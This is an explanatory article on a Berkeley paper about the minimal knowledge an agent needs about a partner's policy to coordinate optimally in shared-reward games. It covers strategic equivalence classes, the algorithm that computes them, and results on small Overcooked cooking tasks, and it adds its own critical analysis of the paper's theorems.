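# Who Needs to Know? The CHAI study of what an agent must know about its partner to coordinate optimally

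## Which facts about a partner matter

To drive safely among strangers, a driver needs to know which side of the road the others keep to, that they will stop at red lights and that they will take turns at stop signs. The driver does not need to know where the others are going, whether their cars are manual or automatic, or how precisely they control the pedals. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Who Needs to Know?* and show that in any game where the players share one reward, a precise line separates the facts about a partner's behaviour that matter for coordinating well from those that don't. They also show that a program can compute this line for small games.

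Niklas Lauffer, Ameesh Shah, Micah Carroll, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell wrote *Who Needs to Know? Minimal Knowledge for Optimal Coordination* at the University of California, Berkeley, and presented it at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023) publicised the paper in a notice also titled *Who Needs to Know?*, and a gift to the centre helped fund the research. The paper's central idea is to group partners by which responses are best against them. If exactly the same responses are best against two partners, an agent loses nothing by failing to tell them apart, even if they behave differently.

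Lauffer and colleagues assume that the agent already knows what the actions do, what each player can see and what earns reward. The agent is uncertain only about how its partner plays. It knows what the partner wants, because all players receive the same reward.

### Games with one shared reward

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. Nobody can gain at a partner's expense, so the only difficulty is coordinating their choices. In the simplest kind, the players each make one choice at the same time, and then the game ends.

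Most tasks of interest last longer, and each player can't observe everything. The standard model for them is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or DecPOMDP. As Amato (2024) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the world starts in some state, and at each step all agents choose actions at the same time, each using only its own observations. The next state depends on those actions and on chance. Each agent then gets a new observation, which may show only part of that state, and the team receives one joint reward. Lauffer and colleagues study games that end after a fixed number of steps.

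An agent's policy is its full rule for choosing actions. An agent that cannot see the whole state usually does better if it remembers what has happened, so a policy covers every history of actions and observations the agent could have. A *pure* policy assigns one action to each history, while a *mixed* policy can assign probabilities over several. A partner's policy therefore covers situations that may never come up, including the partner's reactions to moves the agent never makes. By Amato's counting formula, an agent with six actions and two possible observations has about 470 billion pure policies in a game of only four steps. Learning exactly which one a partner follows would be hopeless in most tasks, so it matters a good deal whether an agent can manage with less information.

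A little notation helps from here on. Write $\pi_i$ for the policy of agent $i$ and $\pi_{-i}$ for the partner policy, which covers all the other players if there are several (Lauffer and colleagues call it the "co-policy"). Let $R(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ be the total reward the team can expect when they play these policies together. The best-response set is then

$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} R(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

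that is, all the policies that earn agent $i$ the highest expected reward against that partner policy. It is a set, not a single policy, because several policies can tie for best. For games of one step there is a simple test for membership, which von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, proves: a mixed policy is a best response exactly when every action it plays with positive probability is itself a best response. Mixing never beats the best single action, and when two actions tie for best, every mixture of them is best as well.

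Players are in a Nash equilibrium when each player's policy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing policy alone. Everyone driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. Each is also a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it helps only if all the partners follow it. A driver who knows only that the others are in some equilibrium still doesn't know which side of the road to drive on.

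### Knowledge as a set of possible partners

Lauffer and colleagues borrow their account of knowledge from logic, where an agent's knowledge consists of the possible worlds it cannot tell apart. In their account, each world is a partner policy. The set $\Pi'_{-i}$ contains every policy the partner could be following, given what the agent knows. The agent learns by ruling policies out, so a smaller set means it knows more. The set shows only which policies remain possible, not how probable each one is.

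They call such a set *strategically unambiguous* if every policy in it has the same best-response set, so that $\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \mathrm{BR}_i(\pi'_{-i})$ for any two members. Otherwise the set is *strategically ambiguous*. An agent facing an ambiguous set could still choose a policy that does well in expectation if it had a decent guess about its partner, but it could not determine its full set of best responses.

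If an agent knows its partner's policy exactly, the set of policies the partner might have has one member, so it is always unambiguous. For an agent that knows nothing about its partner, the set contains every possible partner policy and is usually ambiguous. But it is unambiguous in a task where each player's best course of action is the same whatever the others do, so the agent needs no information about its partner. One of the paper's cooking tasks is like this, provided the partners themselves play sensibly.

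A second definition identifies the amount of knowledge between these extremes that the paper is concerned with. An unambiguous set *contains no irrelevant information* if adding any further policy to it would make it ambiguous. A larger set means less knowledge, so such a set describes an agent that knows nothing it could do without. If the agent knows that the others drive on the right and also that one of them is heading for the airport, its set is smaller than necessary. Forgetting the destination would enlarge the set without changing which responses are best, but forgetting the side of the road would change them.

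These definitions lead to the *strategic equivalence relation*. Two partner policies are strategically equivalent for agent $i$, written $\pi_{-i} \sim_i \pi'_{-i}$, if and only if they have the same best-response set. The relation sorts all partner policies into strategic equivalence classes, each of which gathers every policy with one particular best-response set. Theorem 1 connects the classes to knowledge: the unambiguous sets that contain no irrelevant information are exactly the preimages of the best-response map. (The preimage of a best-response set $S$ is the collection of all partner policies $\pi_{-i}$ with $\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = S$, which is to say a strategic equivalence class.)

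The proof starts with a best-response set $S$ that some partner policy produces and defines $B$ as the collection of all partner policies that produce it. Every policy in $B$ has the best-response set $S$, so $B$ is unambiguous. Any policy outside $B$ has a different best-response set, so adding it would create ambiguity. Hence $B$ contains no irrelevant information.

Conversely, suppose $B$ is an unambiguous set that contains no irrelevant information. All policies in $B$ share one best-response set, $S$. If a policy outside $B$ also had best-response set $S$, adding it to $B$ would keep the set unambiguous, which contradicts the assumption that $B$ contains no irrelevant information. So $B$ contains every policy with best-response set $S$, and it is the preimage of $S$.

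The theorem is close to a restatement of the definitions, and most of the intellectual work went into choosing them. It is still useful because it shows that the classes cover the whole space of partner policies without overlapping, since each policy has exactly one best-response set, and that no other division into unambiguous sets has fewer parts. The argument doesn't require the players to share a reward. Lauffer and colleagues note that their theory extends to games with conflicting interests and that they keep to common-payoff games for computational reasons.

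### A game with two rows and three columns

The paper illustrates the classes with a small game. Player X chooses row A or B, and player Y simultaneously chooses column C, D or E. Both receive the number in the cell where their choices meet.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose Y plays a mixed policy, and let $q$ be the probability that Y chooses D. Row A pays 1 unless Y chooses D, so X expects $1 - q$ from A. Row B pays only when Y chooses D, so X expects $q$ from B. Everything X cares about turns on how $q$ compares with one half:

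- If $q < 1/2$, A is the only best response.
- If $q > 1/2$, B is the only best response.
- If $q = 1/2$, both rows earn one half, and A, B and every mixture of them are best responses.

Those are the three strategic equivalence classes. A partner who always plays C, a partner who always plays E and a partner who plays C, D and E with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 per cent are all in the class where $q < 1/2$, because A is the only best response to each of them. How Y divides its play between C and E never matters to X. Y's mixed policies form a triangle with C, D and E at its corners, and the line where $q = 1/2$ cuts off the corner at D. That line is one class, and the pieces on either side of it are the other two.

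Partner policies in the same class can still lead to different team rewards. Row A earns 1 against a partner who never plays D and 0.6 against a partner with $q = 0.4$, although A is the best response to both. Lauffer and colleagues therefore define a finer grouping, the valued strategic equivalence class, whose members share both the best-response set and the reward it earns. Their algorithm computes these finer classes.

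The example also shows why knowing only that a partner is playing a Nash equilibrium is not enough. A against C is an equilibrium, and so is A against any mixture of C and E, which makes infinitely many. B against D is another. All of these give the team a payoff of 1. In a worse equilibrium, X plays its rows with equal probability, Y plays D half the time, and the team's expected payoff is only one half. The classes reduce these infinitely many cases to three.

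Each player has its own classes. If $p$ is the probability that X plays A, then C and E each earn Y an expected $p$, and D earns $1 - p$. Y needs to know whether $p$ is above, below or equal to one half, and its best responses include either both C and E or neither. In other games, one player can need to know a great deal about its partner while the partner needs to know nothing about it.

### How minimal the minimum is

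Lauffer and colleagues describe the class of the partner's policy as the minimum an agent must know to compute its *set* of best responses. When they discuss the matrix game, they say that X only needs to know the class to play optimally. Knowing the class is enough, but X can play optimally while knowing less.

Suppose X knows only that $q$ is at most one half. A is then optimal against every partner X has not ruled out, because it is the unique best response when $q$ is below one half and ties with B when $q$ is exactly one half. Under the paper's definition, this set of partners is still strategically ambiguous, because the best-response set includes B only when $q = 1/2$. Lauffer and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their definitions and the arithmetic above. The knowledge they call minimal therefore determines the whole best-response set, which can be more than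 an agent needs to choose one optimal action.

In this game the gap is only a line of no width, and it disappears if Y can use only pure policies. There are then two classes, {C, E} and {D}, one for each row X might need to play. Ties can bring the gap back. If we add a column F that gives a reward of 1 whichever row X picks, F forms a class of its own, even though an agent unable to tell C from F could play A and still act optimally. Such ties are common in tasks with many steps, where different routes often earn the same reward.

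With mixed policies the gap can grow very large. Lauffer and colleagues describe a game in which two players each pick one of several actions and earn 1 if they match. If the partner mixes equally over a group of actions, the agent's best responses are exactly the actions in that group. Each non-empty group therefore defines a separate class of partners, which makes 1,023 classes with ten actions. But to choose one optimal action, the agent only has to know one action that its partner plays at least as often as any other, so ten overlapping sets of partners, one for each action, are enough.

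Grouping partner policies by their whole set of best responses puts each policy in exactly one class. Game theorists have long divided mixed policies into best-response regions, which can overlap. The region of an action contains every partner policy against which that action is best, so neighbouring regions share their boundaries. In one of von Stengel's examples, the row player has three rows, which are best when the column player's probability of choosing the second column is between 0 and 1/3, between 1/3 and 2/3, and between 2/3 and 1 respectively. Two rows tie at 1/3 and at 2/3, so there are three regions but, by the paper's definition, five classes. The regions are all one needs in order to act, but a partner on a boundary belongs to two of them.

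Partners therefore can't be sorted into groups by whether some action is optimal against both. In the matrix game, A is optimal against partners with $q = 0.3$ and $q = 0.5$, and B is optimal against partners with $q = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$, but no action is optimal against both $q = 0.3$ and $q = 0.7$. The partner with $q = 0.5$ could go in either group, and the choice would be arbitrary. Requiring equal best-response sets removes that choice and gives a single answer for each game, though it creates some extra classes. The full set may also be worth having for other reasons, for instance if a designer wants to pick among equally rewarding policies on some further ground.

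The definition is also strict in that it ignores how much is at stake. Partners with $q = 0.49$ and $q = 0.51$ fall in different classes, yet X would lose only 0.02 in expected reward by playing the wrong row against either. Lauffer and colleagues are less strict in their driving example, where they say that a driver may ignore the fine-grained acceleration of other cars. Under their mathematical definition, a slight difference in acceleration would be relevant if it changed the exact best moment to brake, even if it hardly affected anyone's safety.

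### Earlier ways to trim a partner model

The closest earlier work took the stakes into account from the start. Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, asked how many models of another agent are worth keeping, and tested their answer on a simulated classroom in which a bully must predict how a teacher will punish. They began with 66 candidate models of the teacher. Merging models that produce the same behaviour in the teacher left four or five, depending on the type of bully. They then merged any model that the bully could mistake for another without losing expected utility, which left between two and four. When they allowed a loss of up to 10 per cent, seven of the 66 types of bully needed only a single model, which amounts to not modelling the teacher at all.

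Their no-cost test is looser than equality of best-response sets. In the matrix game, it gives two classes of partner while strategic equivalence gives three, because X can treat a partner with $q = 1/2$ as either of the others without loss. Which class that partner joins depends on the order in which X goes through its list and how it breaks ties. Their test is the better measure of what an agent must know if it only has to act.

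Other researchers used the structure of the task to reduce what an agent must know about its partners. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, observe that a waiter may not need to know how the cook prepares a dish, only how long it will take. Their method, influence-based abstraction, condenses the other agents' policies into a description of how they affect one agent's own part of the problem, and they prove that this description is enough to compute an exact best response. Because the description keeps whatever the agent needs to predict its own observations and rewards, it can include differences between partners that don't change the best response. For example, it can distinguish a cook who takes ten minutes from one who takes eleven, even when the waiter would do the same thing either way.

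Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, had already used the phrase "strategic relevance" for a yes-or-no question about pairs of decisions. In their example, Alice considers poisoning a tree that blocks her view, and her neighbour Bob may call a tree doctor if he sees that the tree is sick. Alice needs to know Bob's rule for calling the doctor, but Bob does not need to know Alice's rule for poisoning the tree because he can see the tree's state. In the later paper's terms, all of Alice's possible rules fall into one class for Bob. Koller and Milch determine whether a rule matters from a diagram of which variables depend on which. The diagram can show that Bob's rule matters to Alice, but not which differences between his possible rules matter.

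Both of these methods need a model that already specifies how the parts of the problem depend on one another. Oliehoek and colleagues use separate state variables, and Koller and Milch use a diagram of decisions. Lauffer and colleagues assume no such structure in how the agents affect each other and derive the classes from the game's rules and rewards alone.

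## How the classes are computed

The computation is short for a one-step game. It consists of listing the partner's pure policies, finding the agent's best responses to each, and grouping the policies that have the same best responses. In the matrix game, this takes three small calculations, one each for C, D and E.

Lauffer and colleagues define the classes for both pure and mixed policies but compute them only for pure ones, because allowing mixed policies can produce far too many classes. The number of pure classes can never exceed the number of pure policies the partner has. The number of mixed classes is always finite, because a best-response set consists of certain pure policies and all mixtures of them, but it can be exponential in the number of pure policies. In the matching game, where both players earn 1 if they pick the same one of $n$ actions, there are $n$ classes of pure partners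 and $2^n - 1$ classes of mixed ones, or three and seven when there are three actions.

The restriction to pure policies leaves any partner who randomises out of the computed classes. It doesn't lower the best reward a team can reach, because a common-payoff game always has an optimal joint policy that is pure.

In principle, the same method works for a game of several steps if one treats each complete policy as a single action, but there are soon too many policies to list. In a standard test problem, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other, and at each step each agent can listen or open either door. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2014) counts 729 pairs of pure policies when the game lasts two steps, about $2 \times 10^{14}$ when it lasts four and about $10^{60}$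 when it lasts six. Lauffer and colleagues therefore build the classes one step at a time, starting from the end of the game.

### Why the classes must carry a value

A program that works backwards needs the value of the later steps, because the best action now may depend on it. The plain strategic equivalence classes don't contain this value. In the matrix game, where $q$ is the probability that Y plays D, partners with $q = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$ share a class, although A earns 0.8 against the first and 0.7 against the second.

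In a longer version of the game, X first chooses between playing the matrix game and stopping with a guaranteed reward of 0.75. X should play if $q = 0.2$ and stop if $q = 0.3$. A program that merged these two partners while solving the matrix game could not then work out X's best first move.

Such partners fall into different valued strategic equivalence classes, because the best responses to members of a valued class must also earn the same reward. A plain class can contain many valued classes.

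### The class graph

Listing every policy in every class would take as much space as listing the policies themselves. Lauffer and colleagues instead store the valued classes in a directed acyclic graph, which consists of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier node. The arrows follow the order of play, and each agent has its own graph. When the players can see the whole state of the game, each node holds

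- a state;
- the actions that partners in the class take in that state;
- the agent's best actions there, $A^*$;
- the reward $V^*$ that the team can expect from that state onwards if the agent plays one of them and continues to respond well;
- arrows to nodes for the states that can come next.

The arrows are necessary because an action's value depends on how everyone plays afterwards. Each node for the starting state is a root, and a root together with all the nodes reachable from it describes one class of complete partner policies. Different classes can share later nodes, which the graph stores only once.

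When the players see only part of the state, each node instead corresponds to a history of the agent's actions and observations, with an arrow for each action-observation pair that could come next. The node covers only the partner policies *consistent* with that history, meaning those under which the agent could have made those observations.

### From the last step to the first

Algorithm 1 in the paper fills in this graph backwards. It relies on a quantity $Q_i^*(\pi_{-i}, h, a)$, the reward that the team can expect from history $h$ onwards if agent $i$ takes action $a$ now and then responds as well as possible to the partner policy $\pi_{-i}$. Richard Bellman's principle of optimality gives it a recursive form:

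$$Q_i^*(\pi_{-i}, h, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i^*(\pi_{-i}, h + (a, o), a') \,\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the current step, $o$ is the agent's next observation, and $h + (a, o)$ is the history with the new action and observation added. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and equals 1 if they count in full. The expectation averages over everything the agent can't be sure of, such as the present state and what the partner has observed.

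At each step the program does the following:

1. It goes through all the joint policies that the players could have followed up to this point and, for each agent, all the histories that could have resulted.
2. For each history, it lists the ways the partner could continue. Each candidate specifies what the partner does now, for every history the partner might itself have had, and picks one node from the next step for each action and observation that could follow.
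3. For each candidate, it computes $Q_i^*$ for all the agent's current actions, using the values stored in the chosen nodes. The largest of these is $V^*$, and the actions that reach it form $A^*$.
4. It groups candidates with the same $A^*$ and $V^*$, and adds the resulting nodes and arrows to the graph.

At the last step there are no later nodes to pick, so the program compares only immediate rewards. The graph is complete once the program has processed the first step.

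The program loops over every possible past policy because what an agent should believe about the hidden state and its partner's observations depends on how everyone has played so far. Since the program works backwards from the end of the game, it hasn't computed that earlier play yet. In a deterministic game, pure policies produce only one sequence of states, so the program can loop over sequences of actions instead of complete policies. Lauffer and colleagues use this shortcut in all their speed tests.

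*Who Needs to Know?* illustrates a backward step with a two-step game in which the players' first actions lead to one of two final states. Suppose the partner plays *a* first, then *a* in one final state and *b* in the other. If the agent can earn 1 against this partner in both states, its two first actions are equally good, so the program records $A^* = \{a, b\}$ and $V^* = 1$. The complete graph for this game has six roots.

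If the players can see the whole state, an optimal policy can depend on the current state alone, so a simpler version of the algorithm works on states instead of histories. Lauffer and colleagues use this version to compute classes over subgame perfect equilibria, in which each player responds optimally to the others from every state onwards, including states that play never reaches. Two partners therefore count as equivalent at a state only if they are equivalent at every state that could follow it, even after a poor move.

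### Where the recursion splits too finely

Theorem 2 is meant to justify building the classes step by step. By this theorem, two partner policies consistent with history $h$ are in the same valued class at $h$ if and only if

1. the agent has the same best actions at $h$ against both, and these actions have the same value $V^*$;
2. after each of those best actions, and each observation that could follow, the two policies are again in the same valued class.

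The "if" half holds because, when both conditions are true, the agent should choose from the same actions now and the same continuations later, so its full best-response sets match. The first condition makes the values match too.

A small counterexample, which isn't in the paper, shows that the "only if" half fails. Suppose a game has two steps and no discounting, and the reward depends only on the partner's moves, which the agent can't see. The team earns 1 for each *x* the partner plays and 0 for each *y*. One partner plays *x* then *y*, and another plays *y* then *x*. Every agent policy earns a total of 1 with either partner, so every policy is a best response to both, and the two partners are in the same valued class by definition. After the first step, however, the remaining play is worth 0 with the first partner and 1 with the second. They are then in different valued classes, so the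 second condition fails.

The paper's proof does not account for this because it treats membership of a valued class as only having the same best-response set. It has no step showing that equal totals imply equal values at each later point, and they don't. Chance can produce the same mismatch without any early reward. If both players see a coin toss before the partner's only move, a partner who plays *x* on heads and *y* on tails has the same overall value as one who does the opposite, but their values differ once the coin has landed.

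The two conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, so a recursion that enforces both can split what the definition treats as a single class. This error is fairly harmless for an agent using the result, because the recursion never groups partners who require different responses. It matters more when counting classes, because the count can be too high.

Lauffer and colleagues also allow the program to merge nodes that have the same history, best actions and value. In the counterexample, this would put the two partners back in one root node. But it can also merge partners who require different actions later, so one has to follow the arrows to tell their classes apart. The number of merged nodes therefore can't be used as the number of classes.

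A remark in the paper's appendix has a different flaw. Designers often want classes only for partners who play sensibly, and computing all the classes and then discarding most of them would be wasteful. For partially observed games, Lauffer and colleagues suggest narrowing the search at each backward step by repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the partner does. They state that in common-payoff games this leaves only the equilibria.

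*Who Needs to Know?* doesn't test this remark against the two-action matching game, which shows that elimination can leave much more. Action *a* is better if the partner plays *a*, and *b* is better if the partner plays *b*, so neither strictly dominates and all four pairs of actions survive. These include the two mismatches, which aren't equilibria because either player would gain by switching. The mistake doesn't affect the method for fully observed games, which finds equilibria directly, or the basic form of Algorithm 1, which computes best-response policies without the elimination step.

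### Speed and its limits

Nobody had computed strategic equivalence classes before, so Lauffer and colleagues wrote their own baseline for comparison. This enumerative baseline turns the whole game into a one-step game in which each action is a complete policy, then groups the partner's policies by best response. The test task comes from Overcooked, a grid-world cooking game, and has two cooks who must time their deliveries to a single pot. The researchers lengthened the game step by step and measured how long each program took.

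Algorithm 1 was so much faster than the baseline that the results need a logarithmic scale. The version for fully observed games was faster still, but its task was easier because the cooks could see each other.

The CHAI researchers also compared Algorithm 1 with an established method for finding all of an agent's best-response policies, from Szer and Charpillet's *Point-based Dynamic Programming for DEC-POMDPs* (2006). Like Algorithm 1, this exact method builds policies backwards from the last step. At each stage, it extends the policies it has kept in every possible way, works out every belief an agent could hold about the state and the partner's remaining policy, and keeps a best policy for each belief. This avoids work on beliefs that could never arise, which had limited an earlier method, but the number of beliefs still grows exponentially. On the cooking task, the method hit the 30-minute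 time limit when the game lasted more than two steps.

That result is consistent with the method's original tests. Szer and Charpillet ran it on games of up to five steps in a problem where two agents share a communication channel, but it could handle only three steps on the tiger problem. Lauffer and colleagues wrote both programs in Python with the same data structures and gave both the shortcut for deterministic games. They also counted how often each program searched for a best action or policy, and the counts followed the same trend as the running times. The gap in running time is therefore unlikely to come from how the programs were written.

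Algorithm 1 saves work in two ways. First, it chooses only among the current actions, because the graph already stores the value of what comes next, while Szer and Charpillet's method chooses among complete policies for the rest of the game. With three actions, two observations and three steps to go, that can mean comparing three actions instead of up to 2,187 policies. Second, once the program has placed several of the partner's possible continuations in the same valued class, it needs only one of them, since the rest would lead to the same best responses and the same reward.

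This second saving is larger when there are fewer classes. If six combinations of action and observation could come next and each has two nodes to choose from, there are 64 ways to choose the nodes. With ten nodes each, there are a million. Some games have as many classes as the partner has policies. For example, if two players who can't see each other try to match actions at each of 20 steps, with two actions to choose from, each of the partner's 1,048,576 possible sequences has a different best response.

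The classes also don't shorten the loop over possible pasts. Even in a deterministic game where two cooks have six actions each, there are 36 joint actions per step and about 60 million sequences of five. If the players don't know the starting state, the number of joint histories still grows exponentially despite the determinism, because each agent can still have many possible sequences of observations (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics*).

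Lauffer and colleagues say their method improves on the state of the art for computing sets of best-response policies. This is a narrower achievement than planning well in DecPOMDPs, where exact methods had already advanced a long way since 2006. Oliehoek and colleagues solved the tiger problem for six steps, with a search that took 46 seconds, and the shared-channel problem for 900 steps. Their planner also groups things that call for the same response, but it does so by merging an agent's own histories when they leave the agent with the same beliefs about the state and the other agents' histories. It looks for one optimal joint policy, whereas the class graph has to cover the best responses to many partners. The two kinds of grouping could probably be combined, since Algorithm 1 still handles each of the agent's histories separately.

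Better grouping cannot make the method fast on every game, because computing a complete graph also solves the planning problem: the highest $V^*$ among the graph's roots is the best reward the team can achieve. The planning problem is NEXP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a nondeterministic computer can solve in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the game's description. Oliehoek and colleagues note that guaranteeing a solution within a fixed distance of the optimum is just as hard.

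Recent planners mostly drop the guarantee of an optimal solution. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, do so to handle longer games. You et al. improve one agent's policy at a time until no agent can do better alone, which may leave the team in a poor equilibrium. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, limit each agent's memory and find a local optimum in polynomial time.

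Lauffer and colleagues expect that larger tasks will need approximations of their method, but small errors are a bigger problem for the classes than for planning. A planner that slightly misjudges an action's value usually loses only a little reward. The classes depend on exact ties between values, so a tiny error can break a tie and put two equivalent partners in different classes. An approximate method would need a threshold for how close two values must be to count as equal, which the exact definition doesn't provide.

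## What the classes look like in small cooperative tasks

The exact method works only for short games, so Lauffer and colleagues tried it on six small tasks. Five take place in Overcooked, the cooking game from their speed tests. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this simplified version of a popular video game to test how well AI agents coordinate with people.

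In their version, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of it. The cooks can't share a tile, so they have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

*Who Needs to Know?* uses simpler kitchens than Carroll and colleagues did. The cooks earn points just for putting vegetables in a pot, and a game lasts 7 to 11 steps instead of 400. The sixth task is a signalling game. The last column below gives the number of strategic equivalence classes that each agent's partners fall into.

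| Task | What each agent sees | Steps | Reward | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in | Everything | 7 | 1 for an onion placed exactly one step after a tomato | 2 |
| Schelling Point | Everything | 8 | 1 for each onion in a pot (2 at best) | 2 |
| Cramped | Everything | 9 | 1 for each onion in a pot (2 at best) | 2 |
| Coordination Ring | Everything | 11 | 1 for an onion and a tomato in the same pot | 1 |
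| Referential game | The sender sees a black or white square, the guesser only a signal of 0 or 1 | One signal, one guess | 1 for a correct guess | 3 |
| Locked-in, view blocked | Not the partner's position or actions | 7 | As in Locked-in | 6 |

In the referential game, the sender has four pure policies: send 0 for black and 1 for white, do the reverse, always send 0, or always send 1. The first two require the guesser to read the signal in opposite ways, so each forms its own class. If the sender always sends the same signal, any guess is right half the time, for an expected reward of one half. Every guesser policy is then a best response, so the last two sender policies share a third class. The guesser's policies also form three classes, with those that ignore the signal making up the third.

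### Why watching can replace an agreement

In Coordination Ring, the two cooks walk around a central island. They can divide the vegetables either way, use either pot and go round in either direction. Lauffer and colleagues found only one class for each agent, and it contains all these variations.

This is possible because a single policy can react differently to different partners. For example, it can send an agent for the tomato if its partner has gone for the onion, and vice versa. The agent doesn't need to know its partner's plan in advance because it can respond to what the partner does. This only works if the agent never reaches a step where its best action depends on what the partner does in that same step. Since the Ring has a single class, it must have no such step, at least with the partners that Lauffer and colleagues considered.

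In a variant of the two-action matching game, X chooses after seeing Y's action instead of at the same time. X can then copy that action, which is a best response whether Y always plays *a* or always plays *b*.

Strictly speaking, the two kinds of Y still have different best-response sets. If Y always plays *a*, X earns the full reward by playing *a* after seeing *a*. X never sees *b*, so the best-response set includes policies that would respond wrongly to it. If Y always plays *b*, the set includes policies that would respond wrongly to *a*. The plain definition therefore still gives two classes, which merge only if X must also respond well to moves that this particular Y never makes.

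The program for fully observed games does demand this, since it compares partners even at states that play never reaches.

### What the counts assume about partners

The program also leaves out many partners, because Lauffer and colleagues computed the Cramped classes only over subgame perfect equilibria. For Schelling Point and the Ring, they specify *trembling-hand* subgame perfect equilibria, but they formally define only subgame perfection.

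In the game theorist Reinhard Selten's idea of the trembling hand, players occasionally choose an action by mistake, so every action has at least a tiny probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's policy is still a best response when the others make such mistakes, even as the probability of a mistake shrinks towards zero.

This refinement rules out partners who do nothing only because the other player does nothing. If two cooks must both step forward now to finish in time, and both stand still, neither can earn the reward by moving alone, so standing still is a subgame perfect equilibrium. But if there is any chance that the partner will step forward by mistake, stepping forward is better. Without the refinement, a partner who stands still would need a separate class, because every response to it earns nothing.

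The refinement does not rule out conventions. If everyone drives on the right, for example, the small chance that someone will drift to the left is no reason to switch sides.

An agent in the Ring needs to know only that its partner plays such an equilibrium, but that is already a lot to know. A partner who stands in the corridor for all 11 steps blocks one way round the island, so the agent must take the other, while a partner who stands on the opposite side calls for a different route. Human partners don't always play equilibria, and the Ring would have more than one class if the program had included every possible partner.

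### What changes when the partner is out of sight

Locked-in has a single pot between the two cooks, who can only turn left, turn right or interact. One cook must put in a tomato and the other must add an onion exactly one step later, or they ruin the soup.

When the cooks can see each other, they don't need to agree on the timing. The cook with the onion can wait at the pot until the tomato goes in, then add the onion on the next step. The two classes differ only in who takes which vegetable. In both, each cook first waits to see which vegetable the other will choose. But if both keep waiting, they eventually have to choose at the same moment, so each must already know which vegetable the other will take.

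In the second version, the pot blocks the cooks' view of each other. The cook with the onion can no longer see when the tomato goes in, so it has to know the timing beforehand. The tomato can go in on step 4, 5 or 6, and the onion goes in one step later. With two ways to divide the vegetables, these three timings make six classes. The kitchen, actions and reward are unchanged, so the extra classes come entirely from the blocked view.

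Each of the six classes has a different best response, so the count isn't inflated by the recursion, which tends to split classes too finely. If anything, the count seems to be one too low, because a partner who never adds a vegetable makes every response worth zero and so belongs in a seventh class. The general algorithm covers this partner because it includes every policy that is a best response to some partner, and doing nothing is a best response to a cook who does nothing. Lauffer and colleagues don't mention this class, although they do count the similar third class in the referential game.

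Schelling Point and Cramped resemble the visible version of Locked-in, because each has one early choice that a cook can't settle by watching its partner. In Schelling Point, both cooks want the same central tile, and if they collide, the move has no effect. The classes differ in who takes the tile first. Once one cook is there, the other's best responses no longer depend on any prior agreement. In Cramped, the classes differ in who collects the onions first.

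### An explanation for good play with people

Lauffer and colleagues conclude from these cases that an agent in Overcooked needs prior knowledge of its partner only when the two must choose between incompatible optimal plans at the same moment. They consider such moments rare, and think this explains why agents can play well with people without training on any human data.

That success was somewhat surprising, because Carroll and colleagues had found that agents trained in self-play, with copies of themselves as partners, did poorly with people. In the Ring, these agents usually acted as if their partner would move in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with a human partner until the human gave way. In a study with 60 people, agents trained with a model of human play did better overall.

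Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues got better results without a human model in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 agents separately in self-play and saved each one at the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to play well with all the saved versions. In games with 114 people, this agent delivered more soups than agents trained in self-play or with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

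Three of the paper's four fully observed kitchens have two classes, so in most of them an agent needs to know something in advance. These kitchens therefore don't show that simultaneous choices are rare. They also can't show how often such choices arise in Overcooked generally, because there are only four, the researchers picked them, and none of the games lasts longer than 11 steps.

The explanation is more convincing if it is about how much such moments matter. In an 8-step game, a collision can use up time that the cooks need for their second onion. In a 400-step game, two cooks who head for the same tile lose a step or two, notice the problem and carry on. The classes don't reflect this difference because they ignore how much is at stake.

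A small game in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how many points agents lose by responding imperfectly to a new partner. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn points while they occupy different green squares, so they lose time if they head for the same one. The researchers trained agents in self-play on many random versions of the game, then paired separately trained agents on a version they had never seen. These pairs scored 0.931 of the maximum, while an agent that responded perfectly would have scored 0.955. Under the game's scoring rules, that difference equals less than two steps of delay in a 100-step game.

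Strouse and colleagues' results also suggest that conventions weren't the main obstacle. When they kept all 32 partners but removed the early and middle versions of each, deliveries with a model of human play fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. The remaining partners had trained separately, so they could still have settled on different conventions. The main thing the agent lost was practice with unskilled partners, who create situations that skilled ones avoid.

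### Failures in unfamiliar states

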